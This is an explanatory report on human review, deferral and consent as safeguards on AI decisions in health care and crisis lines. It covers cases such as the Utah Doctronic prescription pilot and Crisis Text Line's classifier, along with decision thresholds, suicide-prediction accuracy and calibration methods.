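# Human Review and Consent as Safeguards on Automated Decisions in Health Care and Crisis Response

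## Automated decisions in health and crisis work, and the argument for handing some of them over

Hospitals, telehealth companies and crisis lines use software to read scans, estimate patients' risks, renew prescriptions and choose whose message a counsellor answers first. Most of the newer software is artificial intelligence (AI), which learned its task from examples and sometimes goes wrong in ways nobody foresaw. A common safeguard is a rule that makes the software stop when its answer is uncertain or its information conflicts, and pass the decision to a human professional or the person it concerns. The health policy research group KFF wrote in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) that human review is at the forefront of many American policy discussions, and asked who the reviewers are and how anyone overrides the software.

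### Two cases

OneChoice is a program that recommends antibiotics for patients with bacteria in the bloodstream. A doctor reads the recommendation and orders that drug or something else. In *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning*, a study of the program, the physicians' choices matched its recommendation in 79 of 90 cases, and treatment changed in 62 of the 90.

Crisis Text Line is an American service whose volunteers counsel people by text message. One evening in December 2017, a viral Instagram post brought it a record number of texters, one of whom began by writing that they had just taken an overdose. According to the service's *Detecting Crisis*, a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) marked the message as high-risk and moved it to the top of the queue. A counsellor answered within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the texter within the hour. The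 service's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that an earlier version, which searched for keywords, wrongly flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed a texter who wrote of walking towards a bridge.

OneChoice is clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a patient. The crisis classifier makes an automated decision, a choice about a person that takes effect before anyone has approved it. That decision also affects other texters, because moving one person up the queue moves others down. People still handle the conversations. Crisis Text Line's *Code of Conduct* bars volunteers from using third-party AI in connection with texters' conversations for any purpose, including drafting replies.

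*AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a 2026 chart from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body for people who work with health data and software, defines the usual terms for these arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves before anything happens. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person supervises and intervenes if needed. With the human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts without review. Under these definitions, OneChoice has a doctor in the loop, while the crisis queue is ordered with no human in the loop.

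AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* define human oversight as the process by which a qualified person, or a defined group of people, oversees AI systems. AMIA offered this as a draft for participants to work over at a policy summit, as AMIA's *Policy Summit Pre-Reads* make plain, so it is a proposal and not a settled standard. The draft calls human-in-the-loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and splits it into four:

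- a design loop, in which clinicians and patients help to build the tool and refine it;
- a clinical loop, which covers who receives the output and whether they accept, change or override it;
- a governance loop, which covers who approves a tool, for which setting and on what evidence;
- a learning loop, which covers who watches for declining performance and who answers when the model changes.

The safeguard operates in the clinical loop, but it depends on the other three because people have to set the threshold at which the software stops and notice when that threshold no longer works.

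### Stopping, handing over and asking

A system abstains when it withholds its output on cases it classes as too uncertain. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a patient's record is unfamiliar to the model, for example because of missing tests or a data error, COMPOSER marks the patient "indeterminate" and makes no prediction. The mark does not by itself refer the patient to anyone.

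Deferral goes further than abstention because the system passes the case to a named decision-maker. A prescription pilot in Utah uses both, under a contract the state has published. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the company Doctronic to use its AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but not to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient photographs the pill bottle, and if the AI cannot match the name on the label to the patient's verified identity, it abstains and displays an apology and an email address for technical support. If the prescription network Surescripts shows a newer prescription at a different dose, the AI defers to a clinician licensed in Utah.

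Much can go wrong after an automated system stops and before it hands over. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research in which general chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer the user to help. A chatbot that fails in this way detects distress, which could trigger a handover, but has no handover in place.

With fallback to consent, a system that is unsure or has conflicting signals asks the person concerned before anyone does anything to them or about them. This is easy to confuse with notice, which only informs them. As notice, Doctronic must disclose to each user that they are dealing with AI and how the company will use their data, and the user must acknowledge the disclosure before continuing. Under Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the contract, patients also consent to take part and can ask for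 a physician at any point.

Under Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026), starting a conversation counts as accepting the policy, which mentions that automated processes may help set the order in which texters reach a counsellor. A texter has therefore received notice and, in a contractual sense, agreed, but nobody has asked them about any particular decision. The policy also allows the service to give a texter's details to emergency services if the service believes this will prevent death or serious injury, for example where someone plans to act soon and is unwilling or unable to reduce the danger. Consent works as a safeguard only if someone asks the person about a specific act beforehand, and the person can say no and thereby change what happens. Whether an answer given in a crisis is valid is a further problem. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), a report on the American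 suicide and crisis line from a peer-support hotline for trans people, calls for crisis care driven by consent and an end to all non-consensual interventions.

### The parts of the safeguard

Every version of the safeguard needs a trigger, someone to receive the case, information to show them, a default action until they answer, and a rule for who makes the final decision. Designers tend to give the trigger most of their attention.

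Triggers differ in what they respond to. COMPOSER's responds to unfamiliarity. Doctronic's responds to clinical complexity above a set threshold, conflicting information and signs of a complication from the medicine, and patients and pharmacists can also call in a physician. A trigger can also respond to danger rather than doubt. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for crisis messages that patients send to their clinicians. Some of the team were staff of the telehealth company concerned. A list of crisis terms filters the messages, and a statistical model then estimates the probability that each remaining one describes a crisis. The system flags any message at or above 1%, whether or not it is hard to classify. In October 2022 the system caught about 97.5% of true crises among 102,471 messages,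 of which roughly one in 180 was a crisis. About a third of the messages that the model flagged were false alarms.

A system may hand a decision to a physician, a crisis specialist, a volunteer, the patient or another machine. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later extension of COMPOSER that sends cases with risk scores in an uncertain range to a language model, which weighs sepsis against conditions that resemble it. This may well improve the prediction, but the decision has not yet gone to a person. In its draft, AMIA asks that humans review a system's explanations, "not exclusively a secondary AI".

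Human review depends on what the reviewer sees. Swaminathan and colleagues' crisis specialists received the patient's message, the time it was sent and a link to the patient's chart. Doctronic's physicians judge a renewal from a history that the AI has taken, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician may not know about it. Showing a recommendation can also affect the reviewer's judgment. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes clinicians deciding whether to give a patient fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure, with various kinds of AI information on the screen. Some already had a plan and grew more confident when the AI's information fitted it. Less often, a clinician without a plan adopted the AI's. Someone who saw only the final order would count both as agreement with the AI.

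The default action is what happens to a case until someone responds. At the telehealth company, a message that the detector missed stayed in the ordinary workflow, where a person would eventually read it. Before the detector, replies took over nine hours on average; with it, the daily median time to triage was between 8 and 13 minutes. The gain is approximate because this compares an average with medians. In the Utah pilot, a renewal waiting for a physician has not yet gone to the pharmacy. This default hardly matters for a patient with a month of tablets left, but it interrupts treatment for one who took the last tablet this morning.

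Physicians can lose the final say over an automated decision even if the system itself doesn't change. Utah's agreement has a physician check each renewal before it goes out for the first 250 patients, review renewals afterwards for the next 1,000 patients, and then sample 5 to 10% a month. A physician can therefore stop a bad renewal in the first phase, but can only discover it after it has gone out in the second. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since tightened the first phase. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must approve the move.

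### Where the idea came from

Human review and consent predate the automated systems they are now meant to check. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, let such a machine reject a character when a mistake would probably be worse than a refusal. By the 1970s hospital computers were alerting doctors to risky drug combinations or overdue tests and leaving the orders to them. A California court used the phrase "informed consent" in 1957, in the case of a man who was paralysed after a procedure and said his doctors had not explained its risks. Crisis lines had to decide for themselves when to act against a caller's wishes. The Samaritans, founded in London in 1953, long left the decision to the caller, while American lines came to have counsellors seek the caller's cooperation first and send responders without it only if they judged the risk imminent.

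These traditions fit together less neatly than the safeguard suggests. Chow's option applies when a machine is uncertain, whereas informed consent applies regardless of certainty, so a patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon is sure about. A system that asks the patient only when it is uncertain is using consent to fill a gap in its knowledge, and a patient might reasonably want to know why it did not also ask about the decisions it was confident in.

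### The argument

Defenders of the safeguard rarely set out everything they are relying on. Written out, the argument needs at least five premises:

1. Waiting for an answer does less harm than the wrong actions it prevents.
2. The system can pick out the cases it is likely to get wrong.
3. Whoever receives those cases judges them, and judges them better than the system would have.
4. The handover does not move errors onto particular groups.
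5. Where the decision concerns someone's own body, liberty or privacy, that person can make a valid choice, and others will respect it.

The conclusion is that an automated system which is unsure, or whose information conflicts, should stop and hand the decision over.

The first three premises concern the total amount of harm, and all three must hold for a handover to reduce it. If a system is very good at finding its own likely errors and the delay is trivial, but the reviewer does no better than the software, the patient gets a decision of the same quality, only later. If the reviewer is excellent but the system cannot tell its errors from its successes, the reviewer spends the day on cases that were fine while the bad ones go through. The fourth premise concerns who bears the remaining harm, since the total could fall while one group does worse. KFF gives the example of a commercial algorithm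 that used past health spending as a measure of need, and so gave Black patients the same risk scores as White patients who were less sick. A handover that started at a given score would have passed over the same Black patients. The fifth premise applies only where the case goes to the person concerned, and greater accuracy cannot substitute for it.

Professional bodies mostly rely on the third premise. AMIA's *Human Judgement in the Age of Clinical AI* holds that without human involvement, health care loses its main safety mechanism, "contextual judgment under uncertainty". John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in a June 2026 AMA statement that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". Neither remark is evidence that a reviewer who receives a flagged case will handle it better, and AMIA's own draft warns that having a clinician check the output is not enough.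 Engineers pay more attention to the second premise. In *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, Roy (2026) proposed a design in which the model assesses its own uncertainty and calls in a human, but this concept has not yet been tested empirically.

Utah's early figures give some idea of what testing the premises involves. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. So in about six or seven of every hundred requests, the AI recommended renewal but the physician wanted more information first. According to the second premise, a system can identify such cases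 itself. But agreement with a physician doesn't prove that the AI was right, and the sample was small. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although the state has begun an independent review.

Beyond the five premises, which concern the single case, the system as a whole needs someone who has the authority to stop it and who must answer for the result. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed physician reviewing every refill. Under the agreement, either the state's AI office or Doctronic can end the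 pilot at any time and for any reason, but the board could only recommend suspending it.

Who answers for a mistake is less clear. In its published answers, the AI office says that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name and that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement, in which the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce listed rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic clinician who merely served as the named prescriber, relied on the AI and never dealt with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not worked out whether the company behind the AI would bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally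 bears, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

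## Acting too soon and waiting too long

The argument's first premise was that waiting for an answer does less harm than the wrong actions it prevents. Testing this premise requires a way to tell when an action comes too soon and a way to measure the harm caused by waiting.

A decision is premature if it is made before the evidence justifies it, given how much harm a mistake would do and whether it could be undone. A doctor who starts chemotherapy because of a shadow on a lung scan has acted prematurely, even if the shadow proves to be cancer. Malaria can kill quickly and its treatment is comparatively mild, so treating a feverish traveller for it may be a good decision even if the fever turns out to be flu. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable but want nearly 100% certainty before they give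 chemotherapy.

Whether a decision was premature should be judged by what the decision-maker knew at the time, because the outcome is a poor guide. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, but some of these rhythms stop by themselves. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a reappraisal of wearable defibrillators, warns that ending one does not prove the patient would otherwise have died. Similarly, if an ambulance is sent to someone who texted a crisis line and that person is alive the next day, the crew may have prevented a suicide, or the person might not have attempted it anyway.

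### A threshold for acting

Medicine has had a formula for this since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treating it beats leaving it alone. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. It gives a value to each of four outcomes: U1 for treating someone who has the disease, U2 for treating someone who does not, U3 for leaving a sick person untreated and U4 for leaving a healthy person alone. If p is the probability of disease, treatment is worth pU1 + (1 − p)U2 on average, and no treatment is worth pU3 + (1 − p)U4. Treatment is therefore better when

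p(U1 − U3) > (1 − p)(U4 − U2).

The difference U1 − U3 is B, the harm that action averts for someone who needs it. The difference U4 − U2 is H, the harm that action does to someone who does not. Substituting these and solving for p gives the rule

act when p > H / (H + B).

For a crisis service, p is the probability that a person is in danger, B is the benefit of acting if they are, and H is the harm of acting if they are not. The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of B to H. If the two are equal, the service should act when danger is more likely than not. If B is 20 times H, it should act when p is above 1 in 21. H depends partly on whether a mistake can be reversed, so it is small if someone can correct the mistake within an hour and large if nobody can. An action is premature when p is below the threshold for that action, so the same evidence can justify a phone call but fall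 far short of justifying a police visit.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the chance of the bad event twice in the formula, once in p and again in B. This mistake is easy to make with suicide, because the event that the software predicts is also the event that responders are trying to prevent. If p is the chance that a person will attempt suicide, B has to be the benefit of reaching someone who would have made the attempt, without reducing it for the chance that they would not.

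H and B also depend on whose values are used to set them. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, and in their version doubling the weight doubles the threshold. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* describes a proposal by Quanstrum and Hayward to use two thresholds. Doctors would recommend treatment above the upper one and advise against it below the lower one. Between the two, the right choice may depend on the patient's preferences, which is a reason to ask the patient even when the software's risk estimate is perfect.

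### Ten thousand conversations

In a hypothetical example, a crisis service handles 10,000 conversations a day, and in 20 of them the person is at imminent risk, meaning likely to attempt suicide very soon unless something is done. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% flags 18 of the 20. Its specificity is 95%, so it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,980 conversations, or 499. Of the 517 flags, 18 are correct, or 3.5%.

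Suppose that sending police or an ambulance without the person's agreement does 1 unit of harm (H = 1) to someone who did not need it and averts 20 units for someone who did. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8%. A flag alone implies only a 3.5% probability of need, so forced dispatch on every flag would be premature. Over the day it would avert 360 units of harm and do 499. Anyone who thinks forced intervention does more damage would set H higher, and at H = 5 the threshold rises to 20%.

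Now suppose that a counsellor instead asks the person whether they are thinking of suicide and whether they have a plan, and that asking needlessly does 0.05 units of harm. If asking averted as much harm as dispatch, the threshold would be 0.05/20.05, or about 0.25%. That assumption is too generous, because a question cannot by itself treat an overdose. But even if asking averted only 5 units, the threshold would be about 1%, and the risk in a flagged conversation would still be well above it.

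Asking also changes p. Suppose that the answers indicate danger in 80% of the true cases and 10% of the false alarms. That leaves about 14 people at imminent risk and 50 others, so p for this group is about 22%, which is high enough to justify sending an ambulance when the flag alone was not. This works only if enough counsellors are free to ask. About four of the 18 people in danger will also have given answers that sounded safe, and a service that does not follow up after a reassuring answer will miss them.

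The base rate, the share of all conversations that involve imminent risk, matters as much as the classifier. If 200 people in 10,000 were at imminent risk, the same software would flag 180 of them along with 490 others. Its flags would then be right 27% of the time, enough for forced dispatch to pass the 4.8% test. A rule that suits a service whose callers are mostly in acute danger could therefore be reckless in a general wellbeing app.

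The 3.5% is also an average, so some of the people flagged may have a 1% chance of being in danger and others 40%. A service that could tell the two groups apart could send help to the second and question the first. This is one reason why Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, want such tools to report a probability for each person instead of a label of high or low risk. They add that clinicians and patients will reasonably choose different thresholds. For example, a doctor might require a higher risk before admitting a patient who has plenty of support at home.

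Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* reports that nearly a dozen US states now require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal talk and refer the user to help such as the 988 crisis line, but none sets a threshold for ending the conversation. The threshold for a referral should be very low, because giving someone a phone number they don't need does almost no harm. Ending the conversation needs its own threshold, because it could leave someone in danger with nobody to talk to.

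### How well suicide-prediction models do

The classifier in the example is more accurate than most suicide-prediction models, which usually use health records to make predictions months ahead. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies. For most of those models, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

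Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, the models flagged 45% of those who died by suicide and 46% of those later treated in hospital for self-harm. Specificity, the share of other patients correctly left unflagged, was 95% for both. About 6% of the suicide flags and 17% of the self-harm flags were correct. In studies that compared selected cases with selected controls, the models flagged 82% of self-harm cases, but that design is known to exaggerate accuracy. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, and found the models no better than the questionnaires hospitals had used for decades.

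They also calculated how often a typical model's flags would be right in different populations. They assumed that the model flags people who go on to harm themselves ten times as often as people who do not, slightly better than the pooled results. In the general population, 0.1% of its flags for suicide within a year would be right. Among people who had just left hospital after treatment for self-harm, the figure would be 17% for suicide and 66% for another episode of self-harm.

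Those are risks over a year, but a crisis counsellor needs to know the risk tonight. Spittal and colleagues note that 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% within four weeks. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* describes a model that flagged the 5% of discharged patients with the highest predicted risk. Of those it flagged, 1.6% died by suicide within 180 days, and 0.19% within seven days. The flagged group still contained 41% of all the patients who died in that first week. The model had found a group at much higher risk than the rest, but nearly all of them would survive the week without any intervention.

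A newer model has far better results, but much of the improvement comes from the high rate of suicidal behaviour among the patients studied. In *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients*, Peña-Gómez, Fradera and colleagues (2026) used the records of 32,661 adults in mental health care at a hospital in Catalonia, of whom 8.5% had attempted suicide or died by it. Their best model identified 86% of these patients, and 58% of its flags were correct, even though the team had removed previous attempts from the data. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 6% of the patients with no suicidal behaviour. If only one person in 500 were at risk, as in the example above, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. The team has so far tested the model only on past records and plans to test it on new patients.

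Experts disagree about what to do with models of this quality. Spittal and colleagues conclude that they are too inaccurate to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment, and that every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm should have their needs assessed. Seyedsalehi and Fazel respond to this kind of criticism by arguing that a low share of correct flags may not matter if being flagged does no harm and the help offered is useful anyway. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) estimated how high that share must be for a programme to be worth its cost, which they defined as gaining a year of life in full health for $150,000 or less. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls met this standard if about 0.8% of the flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, and a course of cognitive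 behavioural therapy met it at about 1.7%.

Several existing models pass those tests on paper, but the evidence that the calls and the therapy work comes mostly from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. Ross and colleagues had no evidence from people whom software had picked out of a doctor's ordinary patients, and they recommended pilots instead of large programmes. Spittal and colleagues also object that, at the usual cut-offs, the models miss more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves. Even if the help is cheap, a hospital that kept it for flagged patients would turn most of these people away. It seems reasonable to give flagged patients an extra phone call, as long as unflagged patients lose no care, but none of these results supports sending the police because of a score.

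### What delay costs

Much of the evidence on waiting too long comes from sepsis. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, and the most severe form, septic shock, can kill within hours. *Sepsis Stewardship* describes Kumar's classic 2006 study of 2,154 patients with septic shock, in which survival fell by an average of 7.6% with each hour of delay in treatment. In a later study of 17,990 patients, the risk of death rose steadily with each hour of delay from the first to the sixth.

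Later figures for sepsis in general are less dramatic. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* covers 15,317 emergency patients. Of those who received antibiotics within an hour, 35.9% died in hospital, compared with 47.4% of those who waited longer. But after adjustment for severity of illness and other differences, early treatment was associated with only about a 6% lower risk of death, so most of the original gap probably came from differences between the patients. The risk rose more noticeably after about three hours. Among 19,515 children in *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality*, deaths from sepsis increased when the delay exceeded 330 minutes. All of this evidence is observational, because no ethics committee would let researchers randomly delay antibiotics for patients with septic shock. Delay is clearly dangerous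 in shock, but an hour's wait probably does little harm to a stable patient who may not even have an infection.

A handover can delay the order for treatment. In *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the time from a patient's arrival to the doctor's order separately from the time between the order and the treatment, and found that both intervals were associated with deaths in hospital. An alert that sits unread in a reviewer's inbox lengthens the first interval.

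Waiting is worthwhile only if someone learns something in the meantime. Suppose that a person has a chance p of being in danger, and that intervening does H units of harm to someone who is not. An hour's delay does d units of harm to a person in danger, and an hour of investigation has a chance q of showing that a person who is not in danger can be left alone. If the investigation never wrongly clears someone who needs help, waiting an hour causes pd units of harm on average and prevents (1 − p)qH. If H is 1, q is one half and p is 10%, waiting prevents more harm than it causes as long as d is below 4.5. If p is 60%, d must be below a third.

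Doctors already follow a rule of this form. According to the review *Sepsis*, the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines recommend immediate antibiotics, ideally within an hour, for patients who are in shock or who definitely or probably have sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, the guidelines recommend investigating quickly and giving antibiotics within three hours if doctors are still concerned about infection. Shock raises d and a probable diagnosis raises p, and either is enough to justify treating immediately.

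The formula also shows that waiting cannot be right when nobody is on duty to look at the patient or talk to the caller, because q is then zero and the delay only adds danger. A system that sends a case to an inbox that nobody is monitoring is doing nothing for the patient or caller, even if its records list the case as "pending review".

### What happens while nobody answers

The default action can be to do nothing, take a reversible step, or escalate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) describes a system that acts when its confidence is high enough and otherwise falls back to "a safe default", such as manual review. In an emergency, a default that is safe for ten minutes may be deadly after an hour.

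Possible sepsis without shock is the slower kind of emergency. Doing nothing is acceptable for a short time if the patient is stable, but it becomes a worse choice with every hour that passes without a diagnosis. The reversible step is to take blood cultures, run tests and examine the patient again, without committing to treatment. Escalation means giving antibiotics, which is partly reversible because doctors can narrow or stop them when the results come back. The guideline sets a default with a deadline, telling doctors to investigate immediately and treat by the third hour unless the concern has passed. Software that predicts sepsis could follow the same pattern. The model described earlier that marks unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" does nothing for them by default, leaving them in ordinary care with no deadline.

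Deadlines can also cause harm. American hospitals have to report how well they comply with a federal set of timed steps for sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reports criticism that the strict time limits encourage unnecessary antibiotics. It also cites a study in which reviewers who read the same records agreed on the start time in only 36% of cases. A software trigger would at least record when it fired, though the patient may already have been ill for hours.

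A dangerous heart rhythm leaves much less time to act, and doctors used to think any delay in treating it would be fatal. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* reports that they set implanted defibrillators to respond quickly and at fairly low heart rates, accepting more needless shocks in order to prevent sudden death. The MADIT-RIT trial then compared those settings, in 1,500 people, with ones that triggered treatment less readily. According to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*, some devices acted only at 200 beats a minute or more, after 2.5 seconds. Others waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute and 12 seconds at 200 to 249.

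Both changes reduced needless shocks. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that in patients whose devices acted only on very fast rhythms, the risk of an inappropriate shock fell by 79% and the risk of death by 55%. Many of the rhythms would have ended by themselves, and a shock can harm the heart. This is probably the best evidence in emergency medicine for the first premise, since the trial assigned patients at random and counted deaths. The waits lasted seconds, though, and if the rhythm continued, the device treated the patient without having to reach anyone first.

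*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* suggests a phone app through which patients would confirm whether they need the therapy. Any such design would have to deliver a shock if the patient did not respond, because a patient in ventricular fibrillation, when the heart quivers and no longer pumps, cannot use a phone.

Silence is harder to interpret in a crisis conversation. A texter who stops replying may have fallen asleep, lost patience with the service or taken an overdose. If they had already written that they had swallowed the pills, p was above any plausible threshold before they went quiet, and waiting for another message only uses up time. If the service has only a flag that is right 3.5% of the time, the better default is to send a second message or phone them, and to set a fixed time for a counsellor to review the conversation and decide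 what to do. Closing the conversation automatically after 20 minutes without a reply is also a decision about that person, and the service should have to justify it just as it would justify sending an ambulance.

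## How far a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong

The argument's second premise is that a system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Most designs rely on the system's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. If a program puts the chance of pneumonia at 92% and reports pneumonia, its confidence is 92%. In a method called selective prediction, designers set a confidence threshold and the program withholds any answer that falls below it. This protects patients only if the program's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong.

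### Confidence and calibration

Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, imagine two models that make the same diagnosis from the same image and are wrong equally often. One is highly confident when it is wrong, while the other's confidence drops. Only the second helps a hospital decide which images a doctor should look at again.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. An overconfident model lets errors through with too little scrutiny, and an underconfident one sends people cases it could have handled. To measure the mismatch, researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 of 100 answers average 90% confidence but only 70% of them are right, while the other 40 average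 60% confidence and 60% of them are right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 20, or 12 points.

A calibrated model can still be useless as a trigger for human review. If 3% of people have glaucoma, a model that gives everyone a 3% chance of it is perfectly calibrated, but it predicts "no glaucoma" with 97% confidence for every patient, including those who have the disease.

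A model can be uncertain because a case is ambiguous or because the model lacks knowledge. Early pneumonia and mild heart failure can look the same on an X-ray, and more training would not separate them. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. A model that has seen few X-rays of children has epistemic uncertainty, which more examples would resolve. The difference matters to whoever receives the case. A radiologist may be no better than the software at reading the ambiguous X-ray, so the patient needs another test, but a radiologist who has seen thousands of children can probably settle the second case alone. A single confidence score does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. The score may also be high for an unfamiliar patient, which is why the sepsis model COMPOSER has a separate check for unfamiliar records.

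### When to abstain

C. K. Chow, whose character-reading machines could reject a character, published a rule in 1970 for when they should do so. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost d. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than d, so the rule is

abstain when p < 1 − d.

If a clinician's review is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should abstain when its confidence is below 90%. If a review is more than half as bad as an error, a system with only two possible answers should never abstain, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50%.

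In this form the rule treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. Suppose that missing a disease counts as a loss of 20 units, a false alarm as 1 and a review as 0.5. If p is now the probability of disease, the expected loss is 20p for reporting "no disease" and 1 − p for reporting "disease". Review has the smallest expected loss when p is between 2.5% and 50%. The system should therefore refer a patient who is 97% likely to be healthy for review, although it would have cleared the same patient under a flat threshold of 90%.

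With a higher confidence threshold, the system answers fewer cases and, if its confidence is informative, makes fewer errors among them. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on the records of children with epilepsy in Uganda, where specialists are scarce. A language model read the notes from each visit and predicted which drugs the physician had prescribed. It had first worked through the records of 50 patients, comparing its suggestions with the real prescriptions and adding lessons to its own instructions, which produced successive versions of them. The system ran five of these versions on each new case and based its confidence in a prescription on how strongly they agreed on it.

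The table gives the share of answers that matched the physician's prescription. The second group of patients played no part in the training.

| Visits the system answers | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

In the first group, the system disagreed with the physician on 30 of every 100 visits, and 25 of those 30 were in the half where the system was less confident. Handing over a random half of the visits would have caught only 15 of the disagreements. This is good evidence that a system's confidence can help predict its errors.

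Matching the physician's prescription is weaker evidence about patients' health, because a physician may prescribe whatever the clinic has in stock or the family can afford, and a system that matches the prescription has learned those limits too. Rajesh and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the test data, whereas a clinic would have to set them beforehand. They state that nobody has validated the system for prescribing on its own. Measuring confidence by agreement has a further weakness. Neurologists who reviewed a simpler version found that its errors reflected Western prescribing habits. If all five sets of instructions reproduced such a habit, they would lead to the same wrong drug and the system's confidence would be high.

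### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule needs trustworthy probabilities. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without them by reporting a set of possible answers instead of just one. The designer takes past cases with known answers that were not used to train the model, and records the probability the model gave the true answer in each. The designer then uses these probabilities to set how probable the model must consider an answer for it to be included in a new patient's set.

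Suppose a model gives probabilities for pneumonia, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung, and a hospital wants a set of possible diagnoses that includes the true one for at least 80% of patients. For simplicity, the hospital has only nine past patients, and the model gave their true diagnoses probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 35% and 10%. The cut-off is the probability in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the highest, where n is the number of past patients and 1 − α is the target. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is 35%. The set for a new patient therefore includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 35%.

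If the model gives a new patient 80% for pneumonia, 15% for heart failure and 5% for a clot, the set contains only pneumonia and the system can answer. At 48%, 40% and 12%, the set contains both pneumonia and heart failure, so the system hands the case over. At 34%, 33% and 33%, the set is empty, which is also a good reason to hand the case over.

The guarantee holds because the figure for the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked, provided the patient comes from the same population as the other nine. It therefore has an eight in ten chance of being in the top eight, which is high enough to meet the cut-off.

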